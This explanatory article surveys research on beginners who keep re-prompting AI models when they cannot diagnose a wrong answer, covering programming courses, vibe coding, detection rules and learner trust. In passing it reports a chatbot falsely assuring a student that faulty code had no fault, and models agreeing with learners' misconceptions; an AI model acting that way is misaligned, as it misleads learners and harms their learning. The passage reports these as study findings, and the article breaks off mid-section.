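# Unproductive re-prompting: when beginners cannot diagnose a wrong AI answer

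## What happens when a beginner cannot tell why an AI answer is wrong

Unproductive re-prompting happens when a person gets a wrong answer from an AI model, cannot work out what is wrong with it, and keeps sending new versions of the prompt, or request, without getting closer to a right answer. Most of the research comes from introductory programming courses, where the person is a student and the answer is code.

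In a simple hypothetical example, a learner has the results of four students: marks of 80, 70 and 75, and one absence. She asks a chat model for code that averages the marks. The correct average is 75, but the code counts the absence as a mark of zero, divides the total of 225 by four and returns 56.25.

Suppose she replies "still wrong, fix it". This doesn't identify the error, so the model might correct how the program handles the absence, but it might also change the rounding or rewrite a part of the program that worked. If she instead replies "leave out absent students", she supplies the missing fact, and the next version will very probably return 75. She can write the second message only if she already knows that the absence caused the wrong answer, which has little to do with skill at wording prompts.

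### What the model has to go on

A chat model generates each reply from the newest prompt and the conversation history, meaning the earlier prompts and replies. It retains nothing between replies. OpenAI tells developers that each request is independent and that they create a conversation by sending the earlier messages again. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* gives the same instruction. Both companies can also store the conversation for the developer, but the earlier messages still go into the model as input, and OpenAI bills for them. The context window limits how much text one request can involve.

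The model lacks any information the learner has not typed, unless the software around it supplies that information another way. The rule about absences, for example, may be in her head or on the teacher's handout. In *Understanding Student Perceptions, Mistakes, and Debugging Approaches*, Pădurean, Blake and colleagues (2026) studied more than 900 students in a 2024 programming course at the University of Auckland. The students saw each task as a picture with example inputs and outputs, while the model, GPT-4o mini, received only their messages and the dialogue so far. The students' most common mistakes were omissions. The dialogue history matters too, because the faulty code stays in it and the model processes it again before every new attempt. The Auckland tool had a reset button that discarded the history and let the student state the problem from the beginning.

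Many courses add automatic tests, which run the code on a chosen input and compare its output with the known correct answer. For the averaging program, a test could supply 80, 70, 75 and an absence. The correct average is 75, but the program returns 56.25, so the test fails. The learner then knows that the code is wrong, but the failure alone will not show her that the program divided by the wrong number. Tests also cover only the cases that their writer thought of. If all four students in the test were present, the same faulty code would pass. Giacaman, Terragni and colleagues (2026), in *Commenting with Copilot*, checked the tests for three short Java exercises by planting small faults in correct solutions. The tests caught 73% to 84% of the faults, depending on the exercise.

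### The steps of the exchange

Getting working code out of a model takes several steps, and a beginner can fail at any of them. The breakdown below adapts the one in *How Beginning Programmers and Code LLMs (Mis)read Each Other* (Nguyen, Babe and colleagues, 2024).

The learner first forms an intent, which means knowing what the right result would be, even in awkward cases. People often have no view on an awkward case until they meet one. Our learner may not have considered how to treat an absence until she saw 56.25 on the screen.

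To write the prompt, a beginner needs some technical vocabulary and a sense of which details the model will not fill in correctly by itself. In the 2024 Auckland course, the researchers examined about half of the failed first prompts. For a task that asked students to sort one section of a list and leave the rest unchanged, 93% of those prompts did not adequately explain what the program should do. For a task that involved counting negative numbers, the figure was 44%.

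To judge the result, a beginner needs an expected answer, a test or at least a sense of what is plausible. An average cannot be lower than the lowest number that went into it, so 56.25 must be wrong, and noticing this takes arithmetic rather than programming. The error would be harder to notice in a larger class. With 29 students averaging 75 and one absent, the same code returns 72.5, which looks reasonable.

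Finding the fault is harder because the learner has to read the code well enough to connect the symptom to a cause. Here, the total of 225 is correct, so the divisor must be wrong, and it is four because the program counted the absent student. According to earlier research summarised in *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* (Pădurean, Mahapatra and colleagues, 2026), beginners see that a program fails but struggle to turn the failure into an explanation they could check, so they make superficial changes and run it again.

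Finally, the beginner has to choose what to do next. If the request lacked a fact, she can revise the prompt. If the request was complete and the code is still wrong, she can edit the code herself, provided she knows the language well enough. (People who vibe code, meaning they build software through prompts without reading the code, have largely given up this option.) She can also ask a teacher or stop trying.

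Pădurean and colleagues recorded what students did at this point in a 2025 C programming course, again at Auckland and with GPT-4o mini. They analysed 2,636 sessions from 917 students. Hidden tests checked each program, and if it failed, the student could send another prompt or edit the code. The researchers also planted faults in some correct replies, but the figures below exclude those replies.

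| Faulty replies | Students re-prompted | Next reply was correct | Students edited the code | Edited code passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First reply in a session | 51.7% | 43.3% | 45.4% | 63.3% |
| All replies | 60.6% | 31.8% | 34.9% | 54.5% |

The table shows that students usually respond to a failure with another prompt, and that across all faulty replies, this led directly to correct code less than a third of the time. It doesn't prove that editing works better than prompting. An edit counted as a success if the student got the program working at any point before the next prompt, however many runs that took, whereas a prompt had only one reply in which to succeed. Students who chose to edit had probably also seen what was wrong more often than the others.

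Pădurean and colleagues suggest that better diagnosis may help students avoid repeatedly rewording a request when the code needs fixing, or changing the code when the request needs rewording. This is their interpretation, since the logs recorded actions and results, and nobody asked the students at each failure what they thought had caused it.

### When a loop starts and when it does not

A wrong answer leads to a re-prompting loop only under certain conditions. It helps to distinguish detection (noticing that an answer is wrong) from diagnosis (working out what is wrong and why).

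Sometimes the learner doesn't notice the error. She copies 72.5 into her report and goes on to the next task, so no re-prompting loop starts and the conversation log looks like a log of a success. This may be partly due to automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated system over one's own judgement. Nguyen and colleagues considered beginners especially prone to it because beginners struggle to read generated code and have little confidence in their own ability. They gave this as a reason for testing the code automatically in their experiment, but they did not measure it.

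Sometimes a beginner notices that an answer is wrong, because a test has failed or the number looks absurd, but cannot say why. The unproductive loop begins here, because she has no basis for choosing what to do next and another prompt takes little effort. When Pădurean and colleagues asked students in the 2024 course what they did about incorrect code, the 174 whose answers they analysed most often described clarifying their intent or adding detail. Fewer mentioned tracing the code or examining the failed tests, although these show how the program actually behaves. (The tool did not let students edit code, which will have pushed them towards rewording.) Reading the model's explanation does not always help. *RelianceScope* (2026), a study of students solving programming problems with a chatbot, describes 18 students who had trouble interpreting the chatbot's replies. It suggests that the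 effort of understanding them encouraged some students to overwrite their own code or ask for the answer outright.

A vague re-prompt can still succeed by luck. If the model happens to handle the absence correctly on its next attempt, "fix it" produces 75 and the exchange ends, but the learner still doesn't know what was wrong. Re-prompting becomes a loop only when the learner sends several such messages in a row, knowing no more about the fault each time.

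Re-prompting becomes productive iteration when the learner can diagnose the fault or is getting closer to doing so. Each prompt then adds information, removes a fault or narrows down the cause. For example, "Show me the number you divide by" doesn't fix anything, but it helps the learner find the fault because the reply will show a four where she expected a three. A productive run can therefore be longer than an unproductive one, and a learner can move from one to the other in the middle of a conversation.

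### Wheel-spinning in earlier tutoring software

Researchers were studying students who keep trying without making progress before chat models existed. Mathematics tutoring programs commonly give a student problems on one skill until she masters it, for instance by answering three in a row correctly. Some students never do, which researchers call wheel-spinning, after a car stuck in snow or mud. It is usually defined as ten practice opportunities without mastery. Wan and Beck's 2015 conference paper, *Considering the influence of prerequisite performance on wheel spinning*, cites an earlier estimate for ASSISTments, an American online mathematics platform. Counting each student's practice on each skill as one case, 38% of cases were wheel-spinning. In Wan and Beck's own data from the same platform, the share was about 20%, so the figure depends heavily on which students and skills are included.

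Students with the weakest command of the prerequisite skills were wheel-spinning 50% of the time, compared with 10% for those with the strongest. A student who does not understand equivalent fractions, for example, will gain little from more exercises in adding a third to a quarter. However, Wan and Beck also found that a rough measure of general learning ability improved their predictions about as much as the prerequisites did, so the gap in prior knowledge may partly reflect wider difficulties.

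A student who is wheel-spinning and a student who will succeed after a long struggle look alike while they are working, but a teacher or program should probably steer the first towards help and leave the second alone. In *Decision Tree Modeling of Wheel-Spinning and Productive Persistence in Skill Builders*, Kai, Heffernan and colleagues (2018) tried to tell the two apart early. They also criticised the ten-attempt rule, since some skills may legitimately take longer and a student may reach "mastery" with a classmate's answers.

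Later researchers have applied the idea to programming and, more recently, to AI tutors. *Wheel-Spinning Models in a Novice Programming Context* (2020) used data from 114 Filipino students. In *Examining Variation in How Guided AI Tutors Resolve Student Impasses*, Ahtisham, Vanacore and colleagues (2026) analysed 1,260 sessions with a chemistry tutor built on GPT-4o. They counted a student as stuck when she made a conceptual error, expressed uncertainty or asked for help. Each additional stuck turn lowered the odds of recovering on the next turn by 12.7%, so an even chance of recovery would fall to about 47% after one more stuck turn. Some of that decline may reflect weaker students and harder problems, which produce the longest runs of stuck turns.

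Re-prompting is only partly like using tutoring software, where the student makes each attempt herself and the program marks it. In a re-prompting loop the model makes the attempts, so the loop can end with correct code even though the learner has mastered nothing.

### What changes as models get stronger

Giacaman and colleagues cite a finding that in 2023 GitHub Copilot, an assistant that writes code inside an editor, solved around half of a set of first-course programming problems on its first attempt. Current models often solve exercises at that level outright, so beginners now see fewer wrong answers on simple, fully described tasks.

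Giacaman and colleagues gave students three short Java tasks with Copilot every year from 2023 to 2026, and 99.3% of the submissions ended with a program that passed every test. Those students could try as often as they liked, without penalty, and had a picture of the finished code in front of them. The percentage therefore shows that the tasks were solvable, but doesn't measure how often Copilot was right the first time. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Three Years with Classroom AI in Introductory Programming*, rated a sample of AI replies in a Japanese beginners' Python course. They judged 100% correct in 2023, 97.2% in 2024 and 96.3% in 2025. The models hardly got worse over those years, but the students' questions shifted from requests to write code towards error messages and checks of their own work. Ma and colleagues put the remaining errors down partly to prompts that left out the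 code, the error message or an example of the expected output. A further 5% to 8% of replies were correct but unhelpful, for instance because they used techniques the course had not taught yet, and a beginner may well take such a reply for another failure.

Wrong answers have become more concentrated in tasks that are longer or that the learner describes badly. In the 2025 Auckland course, the first reply failed the tests in 33% of sessions on counting negative numbers and 93% of sessions on adding binary numbers. Those replies came from GPT-4o mini, a small model by the standards of late 2026, and a stronger one would bring both figures down. In the 2024 course, students whose first prompt had failed went on to solve the three easier tasks at least 98% of the time, but the three harder ones only 75%, 60% and 44% of the time. They needed only one of the harder tasks for credit, so some of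 them stopped. Of the 1,158 users who wrote reflections for Giacaman and colleagues, 219 said Copilot struggled with complex or specific tasks.

A more capable model helps more with long tasks than with prompts that leave out a necessary fact. A strong model may leave the absent student out of an average, and this will often be right. But some teachers count an absence as zero, and for them 56.25 is the correct answer. A model that hasn't been given the teacher's rule has to assume one or reply with a question.

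## How to recognise an unproductive loop and what it costs

A conversation log records a learner's messages, the model's replies and, in many courses, each version of the code with its test results. It does not show whether she is finding out more about a fault, so teachers and tool designers have to rely on signs such as a run of similar requests or the same failure several times. Each of these signs also appears in conversations that are going well.

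### The cycle of wrong code and new requests

Rahe and Maalej (2025), in *How Do Programming Students Use Generative AI?*, found one such sign in an experiment at the University of Hamburg in November and December 2023. They gave 37 students from a first-semester Java course an exercise designed to be difficult for the model, with optional access to a chatbot. The chatbot ran GPT-3.5, the model students could most easily get at the time. The first of the exercise's two problems gave students a short piece of code that mishandled null, the value Java uses where an object is missing. Students had to find the faulty method and write code that made it crash. Passing null wherever possible did not work, so they had to trace what the program would do. Seven of the 80 solutions the chatbot generated for this problem (8.8%) were correct.

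Twenty-three students used the chatbot. Automatic tests reported the error after every wrong submission, and students could submit as often as they liked.

Rahe and Maalej turned each session into a sequence of events, including wrong and correct submissions, requests for code, requests for information or an explanation, and copying between the chatbot and the answer box. An algorithm then searched for short patterns that occurred at least ten times, allowing up to two other events between the steps. For example, a wrong submission, a code request, a copied passage and another wrong submission counted as "wrong submission, code request, wrong submission", despite the copying in between. This pattern was the most common, with 49 occurrences among 17 of the 23 chatbot users.

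One round of that cycle is not a loop, since anyone may need a second attempt. The 49 occurrences average about three per student, but some students probably contributed far more than others. Two students each sent 13 requests for a fix, while the median chatbot user sent six prompts of any kind. The method was also more likely to pick up patterns that end in failure, because students averaged more than 13 submissions on the first problem and needed only one correct one. What the students did between two failures is more informative.

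Most of them had started with their own work. The majority made at least two submissions before they first asked for code, and nobody's first submission was a generated solution. Once they had asked for code, they tended to use it whole. Rahe and Maalej compared each submission that followed a generated solution with the one before it. In 54.3% of cases the new submission was identical in meaning to the generated code. In another 13.6% the student took over an approach from it, and in 11.1% a piece of syntax. Only 2.5% of the changes followed a written explanation, and the rest had no visible connection to the chatbot. (These percentages leave out the many submissions that students made without consulting the chatbot in between.)

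Students rarely asked why an answer had failed. Of the 177 prompts they sent, 12 requested an explanation of code or of an error, and only two of those asked about a generated answer that had turned out to be wrong. Five others asked what was wrong with some code but left out the error message. The chatbot explained nearly all its solutions anyway, which Rahe and Maalej think may have made further questions seem unnecessary. A "why" question in a log is a fairly good sign that the learner is trying to diagnose the fault, but the lack of one is only weak evidence that they aren't, because hardly anyone asked.

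A large change in the code between submissions is another sign. When students submitted twice without using the chatbot in between, the two versions were 82.2% similar on average, compared with 64.1% when they had used it. With the chatbot, they often replaced a program they would otherwise have repaired. When much of the code changes at once, a learner cannot easily tell which change affected the result.

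A loop can continue after the model has produced the right answer, as it did in one student's log. The chatbot had written a solution that was correct except for the keyword "static", which the course had not yet taught and the test did not accept. The student passed on the test's error message and received a corrected version. The correction was in the first line of the method, but the student copied only the lines below it. The same error came back, and the student repeatedly told the chatbot that it had not fixed the problem. The student submitted a correct answer nine minutes after first receiving one. A teacher who read only the chat might well have blamed the model for the repeated errors.

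### How often longer runs occur

Rahe and Maalej chose a task that an old model failed, so their results show how students behave when answers are wrong, but are limited evidence of how often this happens in ordinary coursework. *AI-Assisted Help-Seeking Trajectories in Programming Education from an SRL-Informed Perspective* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) is a later study of two full offerings of an introductory Python course at a Japanese university, in 2024 and 2025, in which students could use a stronger model, GPT-4o. The researchers split the conversations by task, which gave 635 sessions from 71 students.

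Two researchers sorted the 1,290 prompts in these sessions by the kind of help the student wanted. Two-thirds were debugging requests, in which the student pasted an error message, asked for a correction or asked whether some code was right. Ma and colleagues then classed a session as "debugging persistence" if it contained at least three debugging requests in a row. Eighty sessions (12.6%) met this rule. More than half of all sessions had only one prompt and so could not meet it. Among the rest, the share was about 27%.

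Students in the persistent sessions submitted code 11.90 times on average, compared with 4.82 times in single-prompt sessions. Their scores were about the same, at 4.49 and 4.34 out of 5, because students could resubmit until they passed and eventually solved 98% of the tasks they attempted. A teacher could therefore identify these students from their number of submissions, but not from their marks alone.

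Re-prompting may not have caused the extra submissions, because a student who finds a task hard will probably both submit more often and ask for more help. Ma and colleagues checked this by separating the tasks that the instructor considered easy from the harder ones, and the difference in submissions appeared in both groups. That makes task difficulty a less likely explanation, although a task the instructor considers easy may still be hard for a particular student. The submission counts also varied so widely that a few very long sessions must have raised the average.

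The 12.6% applies to students who used the course's AI tool regularly. Ma and colleagues left out 95 of the 166 enrolled students because they had sent fewer than five prompts. Some of those students may have used another chatbot, and the course's records would not show any loops there.

Most students also kept their exchanges short in a class at Purdue University in spring 2025. Shao, Feijóo-García and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Prompt-Level Trajectories to Understand Student Learning with AI in Programming Education*, collected the chats of 146 students who had one 50-minute lecture to complete a number-guessing game. The students could use the free version of ChatGPT, which the paper identifies as GPT-3.5, or any other model. Fifty-nine stopped after one prompt, and another 40 after two. Shao and colleagues placed eight students in what they called a cycle of dependency, alternating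 between asking for new code and asking for repairs without reaching a stable program.

Another 37 students in that class repeatedly asked for the complete solution, changing mainly the instructions or background material they supplied. Some of them may also have been stuck, since the category includes students who only reworded the request as well as students who added information, such as an assignment sheet they had left out at first.

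These rates are hard to compare because Rahe and Maalej counted single rounds of failure, Ma and colleagues counted runs of at least three requests, and Shao and colleagues judged whole conversations. The proportion of wrong answers probably explains much of the difference. In Hamburg, nearly every solution to the main problem was wrong, so most chatbot users went through the cycle at least once. In the other two courses, many students got what they needed quickly.

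### Two detection rules and their mistakes

Software can detect loops automatically by flagging either a run of debugging requests or a repeated failure. The averaging program from the previous section shows how these rules go wrong. It counts an absent student, so it divides by four and returns 56.25 instead of 75. In each of the four constructed logs below, the learner has already seen 56.25 once, then sends three more requests and runs the program after each reply.

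The debugging rule flags a conversation after three debugging requests in a row, as in the Japanese course. The output rule flags it when the program has returned exactly the same wrong average three times in a row, counting the first.

| Log | The learner's next three requests | Averages returned | Debugging rule | Output rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, a loop | "Still wrong, fix it"; "It's still wrong"; "Please correct the error" | 56.25; 56.25; 56.25 | Correct flag | Correct flag |
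| B, progress | "Show me the number you divide by"; "Why is it four?"; "Leave out absent students" | 56.25; 56.25; 75 | False alarm | False alarm |
| C, a loop | "Write code that averages these marks", in three new wordings | 56.25; 56.25; 56.25 | Miss | Correct flag |
| D, a loop | "Still wrong, fix it", three times | 56; 56.25%; 56 | Correct flag | Miss |

In log B the learner does what a teacher would want. She finds out which number the program divides by, works out why it is wrong and supplies the missing rule. Both rules still raise an alarm, because all three messages are debugging requests and the average stays at 56.25 while she investigates. The debugging rule raises an alarm even on the message that solves the problem.

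The debugging rule misses log C because the learner never asks for a repair. Each message asks for new code, much like the messages of the Purdue students who kept asking for the complete solution. In log D, the model rounds the number or adds a percent sign but still divides by four. The output rule misses this fault because the output changes every time. A looser comparison that ignored symbols and rounded to whole numbers would flag log D, but it would also treat a wrong answer of 74.6 as equal to the correct 75.

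Combining the rules helps only partly. If either rule is enough to raise a flag, the system catches all three loops but also flags log B, which is a false alarm. If both rules are required, it catches only log A and still flags log B. The two logs differ in the content of their messages. "Show me the number you divide by" refers to a particular part of the program, whereas "It's still wrong" could apply to any program.

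A teacher can quickly see that difference, but a tool needs software that interprets each message. Shao and colleagues tried GPT-5 for a similar job, sorting student prompts into types. Its agreement with human coders ranged from nearly perfect to poor, depending on the type, so one of the researchers checked all its labels and corrected the errors. They also worked from finished conversations, whereas a tool meant to interrupt a loop has to judge each message as it arrives. The output rule avoids this problem but needs a test with a known correct answer, which learners outside a course rarely have.

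The threshold of three requests is also a compromise. In the Japanese course, 26 of the 80 flagged sessions had exactly three debugging requests, so a live alarm would have gone off only at the student's last message. A threshold of two would give earlier warning, but it would have nearly doubled the number of alarms by adding at least 68 sessions in which the student stopped after two debugging requests. Many of those students had presumably stopped because they had fixed their code.

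A single conversation can contain both kinds of run. Ma and colleagues print a seven-message session in which a student had to display some text inside quotation marks. Python also uses quotation marks to mark where text begins and ends, and the two uses clashed in the student's code. In the first three messages, the student asked about the code without saying what the output should look like, and sent the same faulty line twice. In the fourth, the student described the desired output, and the model replied with a correct line. The student then typed a version with extra spaces, and over the last three messages removed them and confirmed the result. The seventh submission passed after six failures.

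The debugging rule would flag both the first three messages and the last three. The first three fit the definition of an unproductive loop fairly well, but the last three were productive, since each brought the output closer to what the test required. A flag is therefore better treated as a reason to look at the conversation, or to offer a different kind of help, than as a finding that the student is stuck.

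### Larger programs built by prompting

The exercises so far take a few lines of code and come with tests. Whole applications built by vibe coding have more code to search for a fault and often no test that defines success. Pasting error messages back into the chat is a normal part of vibe coding. Andrej Karpathy, the AI researcher who introduced the term in February 2025, wrote in a post quoted by *Exploring Student-AI Interactions in Vibe Coding* (2025), "When I get error messages I just copy paste them in with no comment". He added that this usually fixed the problem.

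In *Building Software by Rolling the Dice*, Chou, Jiang and colleagues (2025) studied 20 YouTube videos about vibe coding, including seven recordings of people at work that contained 254 prompts. One person without professional training in programming, whom they call V5, spent almost five hours building a website and never opened a code file. Of V5's 79 prompts, 43 contained an error message copied from the screen.

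A pasted error message gives the model information about the fault, unlike "still wrong", so a long series of pasted errors can mean steady progress if each error is new and the previous one has gone. V5's comment "I'm getting the same errors... and it's very frustrating" suggests that this was not happening for at least part of the session. V5 also misdiagnosed a fault in which two operations were changing the same data at the same time. V5 proposed adding delays, but the usual remedy is a lock that makes one operation wait for the other. A delay can make such an error rarer without removing its cause, so the program may appear fixed until the error returns.

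Professional programmers can get stuck in a similar way. Chou and colleagues classed another participant, V4, as highly reliant on AI because more than 40% of V4's prompts were redundant, a measure based on how often people sent prompts with similar intents. V4 was a professional programmer making a 3D game, which was only partly related to V4's background, and said, "I don't know enough about 3D game engines to tell it how to". Only one of V4's 38 prompts contained a copied error message, so a detector that counted pasted errors would have missed this case.

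By contrast, V6, a professional working on a familiar kind of project, checked the code or its changes for 28 of 54 prompts. After one of these checks, V6 said they now had enough information to ask a good question, then named the faulty element on the page. Programming experience helps, but V4's difficulty suggests that knowledge of the subject matters too. Seven recordings are too few to establish this, and people who stream for an audience may let the AI run more freely than they would at work.

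*Vibe Coding in Software Development* (Siddeeq, Waseem and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 266 academic and non-academic sources published up to September 2026. Of the 96 that described how sessions develop over time, 49 reported loops of this kind, in which repeated prompting and patching did not lead to a working program. Twenty-eight of the 49 were empirical studies, and the others included opinion pieces and personal accounts.

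The 49 are publications, not sessions, so they do not show that half of all vibe coding sessions end in a loop. One publication may describe a single bad afternoon or hundreds of sessions, and one that covered only smooth sessions would have had little reason to be among the 96. Siddeeq and colleagues say the evidence shows that such cycles occur, but not how often or under which conditions. They also did not record whether the problem depended on the tools of the time.

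The review did not compare novices with experts, so it cannot show whether experience protects people from such loops, but direct observation of professionals gives some indication. For *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control*, Huang, Reyna and colleagues (2025) watched 13 developers with at least three years of professional experience work with AI agents, tools that can edit and run code themselves, and surveyed 99 more. All 13 kept some control over the design or the code. Nine of them, working in their own field, reviewed every change the agent made. Three worked on unfamiliar tasks and did not always read the code, but they closely watched the agent's decisions and the program's output. One of these three used a debugger, a tool for stepping through a running program, when code misbehaved.

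Huang and colleagues did not measure loops, so these developers may also have repeated themselves at times. But when a prompt failed, the developers could inspect the change, run a test or edit the code by hand, and each gives information that rewording the request does not. They also knew that someone was watching, and most had chosen a task from their own area of expertise.

### What the loop costs

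Unproductive loops most obviously waste time, but the evidence for this is weaker than one might expect. In the Hamburg experiment, chatbot users took 26 minutes on average and the other students less than 15. Much of that gap came from students who did not finish, since they had to stay at least 20 minutes to qualify for a prize draw. Among students who solved both problems, the difference was not statistically significant. Weaker students may also have been more likely to use the chatbot.

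A loop can also leave a learner with a false belief about the task. After several failed attempts in the Hamburg experiment, the chatbot told one student that the faulty code had no fault and that the problem therefore had no solution. The student concluded that the researchers had set an impossible task as a psychological trick, and ended the session. Rahe and Maalej found only one such case, but someone looking only at prompt counts and final marks would not have learned why the student gave up.

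The effect on learning may matter more. In a randomised experiment on this, reported in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 people who had used Python for more than a year. More than half had at least seven years of coding experience, so they were not novices as most studies of this subject use the term. But all of them were new to Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once, such as printing the time every second while other functions run.

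Shen and Tamkin gave participants up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with the Trio library. Half of them, chosen at random, could use an AI assistant based on GPT-4o. The assistant had access to their code and could produce a complete, correct solution to both tasks. Afterwards, all participants took a 14-question quiz without AI, in which they had to find errors in code, read code and explain how Trio works.

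According to Anthropic, where Tamkin works, the AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without AI averaged 67%. The gap is probably a little smaller, because the company's chart shows the second group at about 65%, and the paper reports a difference of 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points. The AI group finished roughly two minutes sooner, which could be due to chance. Because participants were randomly assigned to the groups, the lower quiz scores can be attributed to having the assistant, at least for this library and over this short period.

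The gap was widest on the questions about finding errors. Participants without AI encountered a median of three errors during the tasks, compared with one in the AI group, and fixed them without the assistant. Shen and Tamkin suggest that this practice improved their debugging. If they are right, a learner who asks a model to fix every error misses practice in diagnosis, the skill she would need to get out of the next loop. The experiment did not test this inference.

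Shen and Tamkin watched screen recordings of the sessions and sorted the participants in the AI group by behaviour to see how different uses of the assistant related to learning. In one pattern, which they called "iterative AI debugging", participants repeatedly asked the assistant to find faults or check their code, making 5 to 15 queries each. These participants averaged 24% on the quiz and took 31 minutes, the lowest score and the longest time of any group.

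This group had only four people, so if one of them had scored 60% instead of 24%, the group's average would have risen to 33%. Participants also chose how to use the assistant, so those who understood least may have asked it to debug most. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), a study of how programmers build skill that uses the experiment as supporting evidence, also notes that the groups are small and that Shen and Tamkin report no formal test of where the effect is concentrated.

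It is also unclear how closely these four people's behaviour resembles an unproductive loop. They sent at least five queries each, or at least 20 in total, but Shen and Tamkin counted only nine debugging queries in the entire AI group. More than half of the four people's queries must therefore have been for something else, such as code or explanations. The assistant could also solve both tasks, so these participants, unlike the students in Hamburg, were not facing a model that kept failing.

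The seven participants who asked the assistant only about concepts and resolved their errors themselves averaged 65% in 22 minutes, about the same score as the group without AI. Here too, the participants may have differed in ability from the start, but the result suggests that people can use an assistant while learning without losing much, provided they still diagnose errors themselves.

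## Why learners accept wrong answers and keep trusting the tool

A learner who copies an average of 72.5 into her report, unaware that the program counted an absent student, trusts the answer and so has no reason to re-prompt. If she sees 56.25, realises it is wrong and types "fix it", she no longer trusts the answer, but she trusts the tool to repair it on the next try. That trust helps to keep her in a loop of re-prompting.

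Most research measures trust in answers, usually by planting an error and recording whether people report it, agree with it or use it. Researchers know much less about whether learners trust that another prompt will fix a wrong answer. They have rarely asked learners, after a failed reply, how likely they think the next one is to be right. The evidence comes mainly from what people did next, and people may send another prompt without trusting the tool, simply because they have no better idea.

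Learners' trust also matters inside a re-prompting loop, because they may trust the model's explanation of a fault as they would any other answer. If the model attributes the 56.25 to rounding and the learner believes it, her next few prompts will be about rounding.

Students generally know that these tools make mistakes. In *An Empirical Study on how Computing Students Interact with Large Language Models* (2026), 84% of respondents reported receiving incorrect or confusing answers, and 61% were concerned about becoming too dependent on the tools. But students can't identify a particular wrong answer just from knowing that the tools make mistakes.

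### A statistics chatbot with planted errors

Li, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?*, tested whether learners could spot a chatbot's wrong answers when they had the means and a reason to look. They built an introductory statistics chatbot and programmed it to make specific factual errors about the topics people were studying. The 177 participants, a mix of college students and adult learners, worked through practice problems in an environment similar to Coursera and used the chatbot as they liked. They also had an online textbook and could search the web. Each reply had a button for reporting a problem, and participants could earn a small bonus for using it, according to Stevens News' *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025), a press release from Li's university.

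On average, learners had about a 15% chance of successfully reporting an error. Learners who encountered errors got 25% to 30% of the practice problems right, compared with 60% to 66% in a control group that encountered none. Undetected errors also lowered learners' self-efficacy, their confidence that they could do the work, possibly because learners who trust a wrong explanation and then fail the exercises blame themselves.

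The study was a quasi-experiment without full random assignment, so the groups may have differed in other ways. Li and colleagues used statistical methods to estimate the effect of the errors themselves. A gap of at least 30 percentage points would also be hard to explain by differences between the groups alone.

The 15% probably understates how often people noticed something wrong. A learner may suspect an error but be too unsure to report it, ignore a strange reply and look in the textbook instead, or not want to interrupt her work for a small bonus. The practice results allow a rough estimate of how many noticed. If everyone who noticed an error did as well as the control group, at about 63%, and everyone who missed it got every problem wrong, an average of about 27% would mean that some 43% had noticed. Those who missed the errors must have got some problems right, which would lower that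 figure, but a learner can also notice that a reply is wrong without being able to work out the right answer, which would raise it. Either way, many learners were practising with false information that they had not managed to correct.

Non-native English speakers and people with less experience of chatbots were less likely to report the errors. The errors reduced practice performance most among women and people who knew less about statistics beforehand. A teacher who looked only at who reports errors would therefore miss some of the learners the errors harmed most.

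### Why errors go unnoticed

Some participants checked a reply only if it conflicted with what they already believed. This can save an expert a lot of time, because most of her beliefs about the subject are correct and a wrong answer will usually conflict with one of them. It doesn't work for a novice, who knows too little about the subject to reliably notice wrong answers this way.

People who check an answer only when it conflicts with what they believe will catch errors only in material they already know. Suppose a chatbot wrongly defines a p-value of 0.03 as a 3% chance that a drug has no effect. The p-value is actually the chance of seeing a result at least this extreme if the drug had no effect. A learner who is new to p-values has no belief that conflicts with the wrong definition, so she doesn't check it. A learner who already holds this common misconception becomes more confident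 because the answer matches her belief. If the chatbot gives the correct definition instead, the second learner notices a conflict and spends her time checking a correct answer.

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), when a model gave answers without sources or explanations, participants agreed with 78.2% of the wrong ones and 67.2% of the right ones. They also spent less time on the questions with wrong answers. The researchers had chosen questions that most people got wrong in a pilot study, and they caution that the result probably depends on that choice. But beginners often face questions of this kind, where the wrong answer seems obviously right. Some models also agree with a learner's misconception, and Bo (2025), in *Invisible Saboteurs*, found that 71% of participants did not notice this behaviour.

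People also trust chatbots because they sound eloquent and confident, which makes them appear competent, Li told Stevens News. Participants who had less trust in the chatbot correctly reported its errors more often. *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* (2025), an evaluation of AI feedback on statistics exams, distinguishes errors that students should spot easily from convincing explanations that are wrong. If the feedback rejects "€0.30" because the model answer is "30 cents", most students will realise that they were right. A well-written but false explanation of a statistical concept has no such obvious sign of error. The evaluation did not test this on students, but the distinction helps to explain why detection rates vary so much between studies.

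Clear-looking charts, like fluent prose, can lead beginners to trust flawed output. In *Vibe Visualizing* (2026), beginners used ChatGPT to make data visualisations, and eight of them linked their trust to how clear the charts looked, even when the charts had design flaws they did not recognise. Only three participants tried to verify the data or the analysis. Even some who had said they distrusted the tool did not check, including one who remarked that it can "always get small things wrong, or pretty big things wrong". Participants mostly reacted when something visibly went wrong.

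Learners also defer to the chatbot when a topic is new to them. Several of Li and colleagues' participants felt that it knew better than they did. This is often reasonable, because a chatbot may well be right more often than a beginner. But deferring doesn't help her when a particular reply is wrong, and it removes her reason to examine that reply more closely.

Finally, checking takes effort. *Conversations over Clicks* (2025), a study of how learners search for information with chatbots, notes that long, plausible replies give learners more to verify, while skipping the check has no immediate consequence for them. The work then falls to teachers and others who evaluate the result. Hypothetically, if one reply in 20 is wrong and each check takes three minutes, a learner will spend an hour to catch one error, assuming she recognises it. A later paper by Li, Song and colleagues, *Supporting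 Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots* (2026), also lists cognitive overload and a preference for short-term gains, along with overtrust, among the reasons learners miss errors. The bonus in the 2025 study should have made checking more worthwhile, but reporting remained rare, so either the bonus was too small or effort was only part of the problem.

### When learners catch more of the errors

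*When LLMs Hallucinate*, a randomised trial that Steinbach, Bhandari and colleagues presented in 2025, seems to contradict the statistics study. The researchers gave 252 learners twelve mathematics problems on a tutoring platform. One group received accurate feedback written by a language model. The feedback contained errors in half of the cases for a second group and in every case for a third, while a control group received no feedback. Learning gain was the difference between learners' scores on the same questions before and after each lesson.

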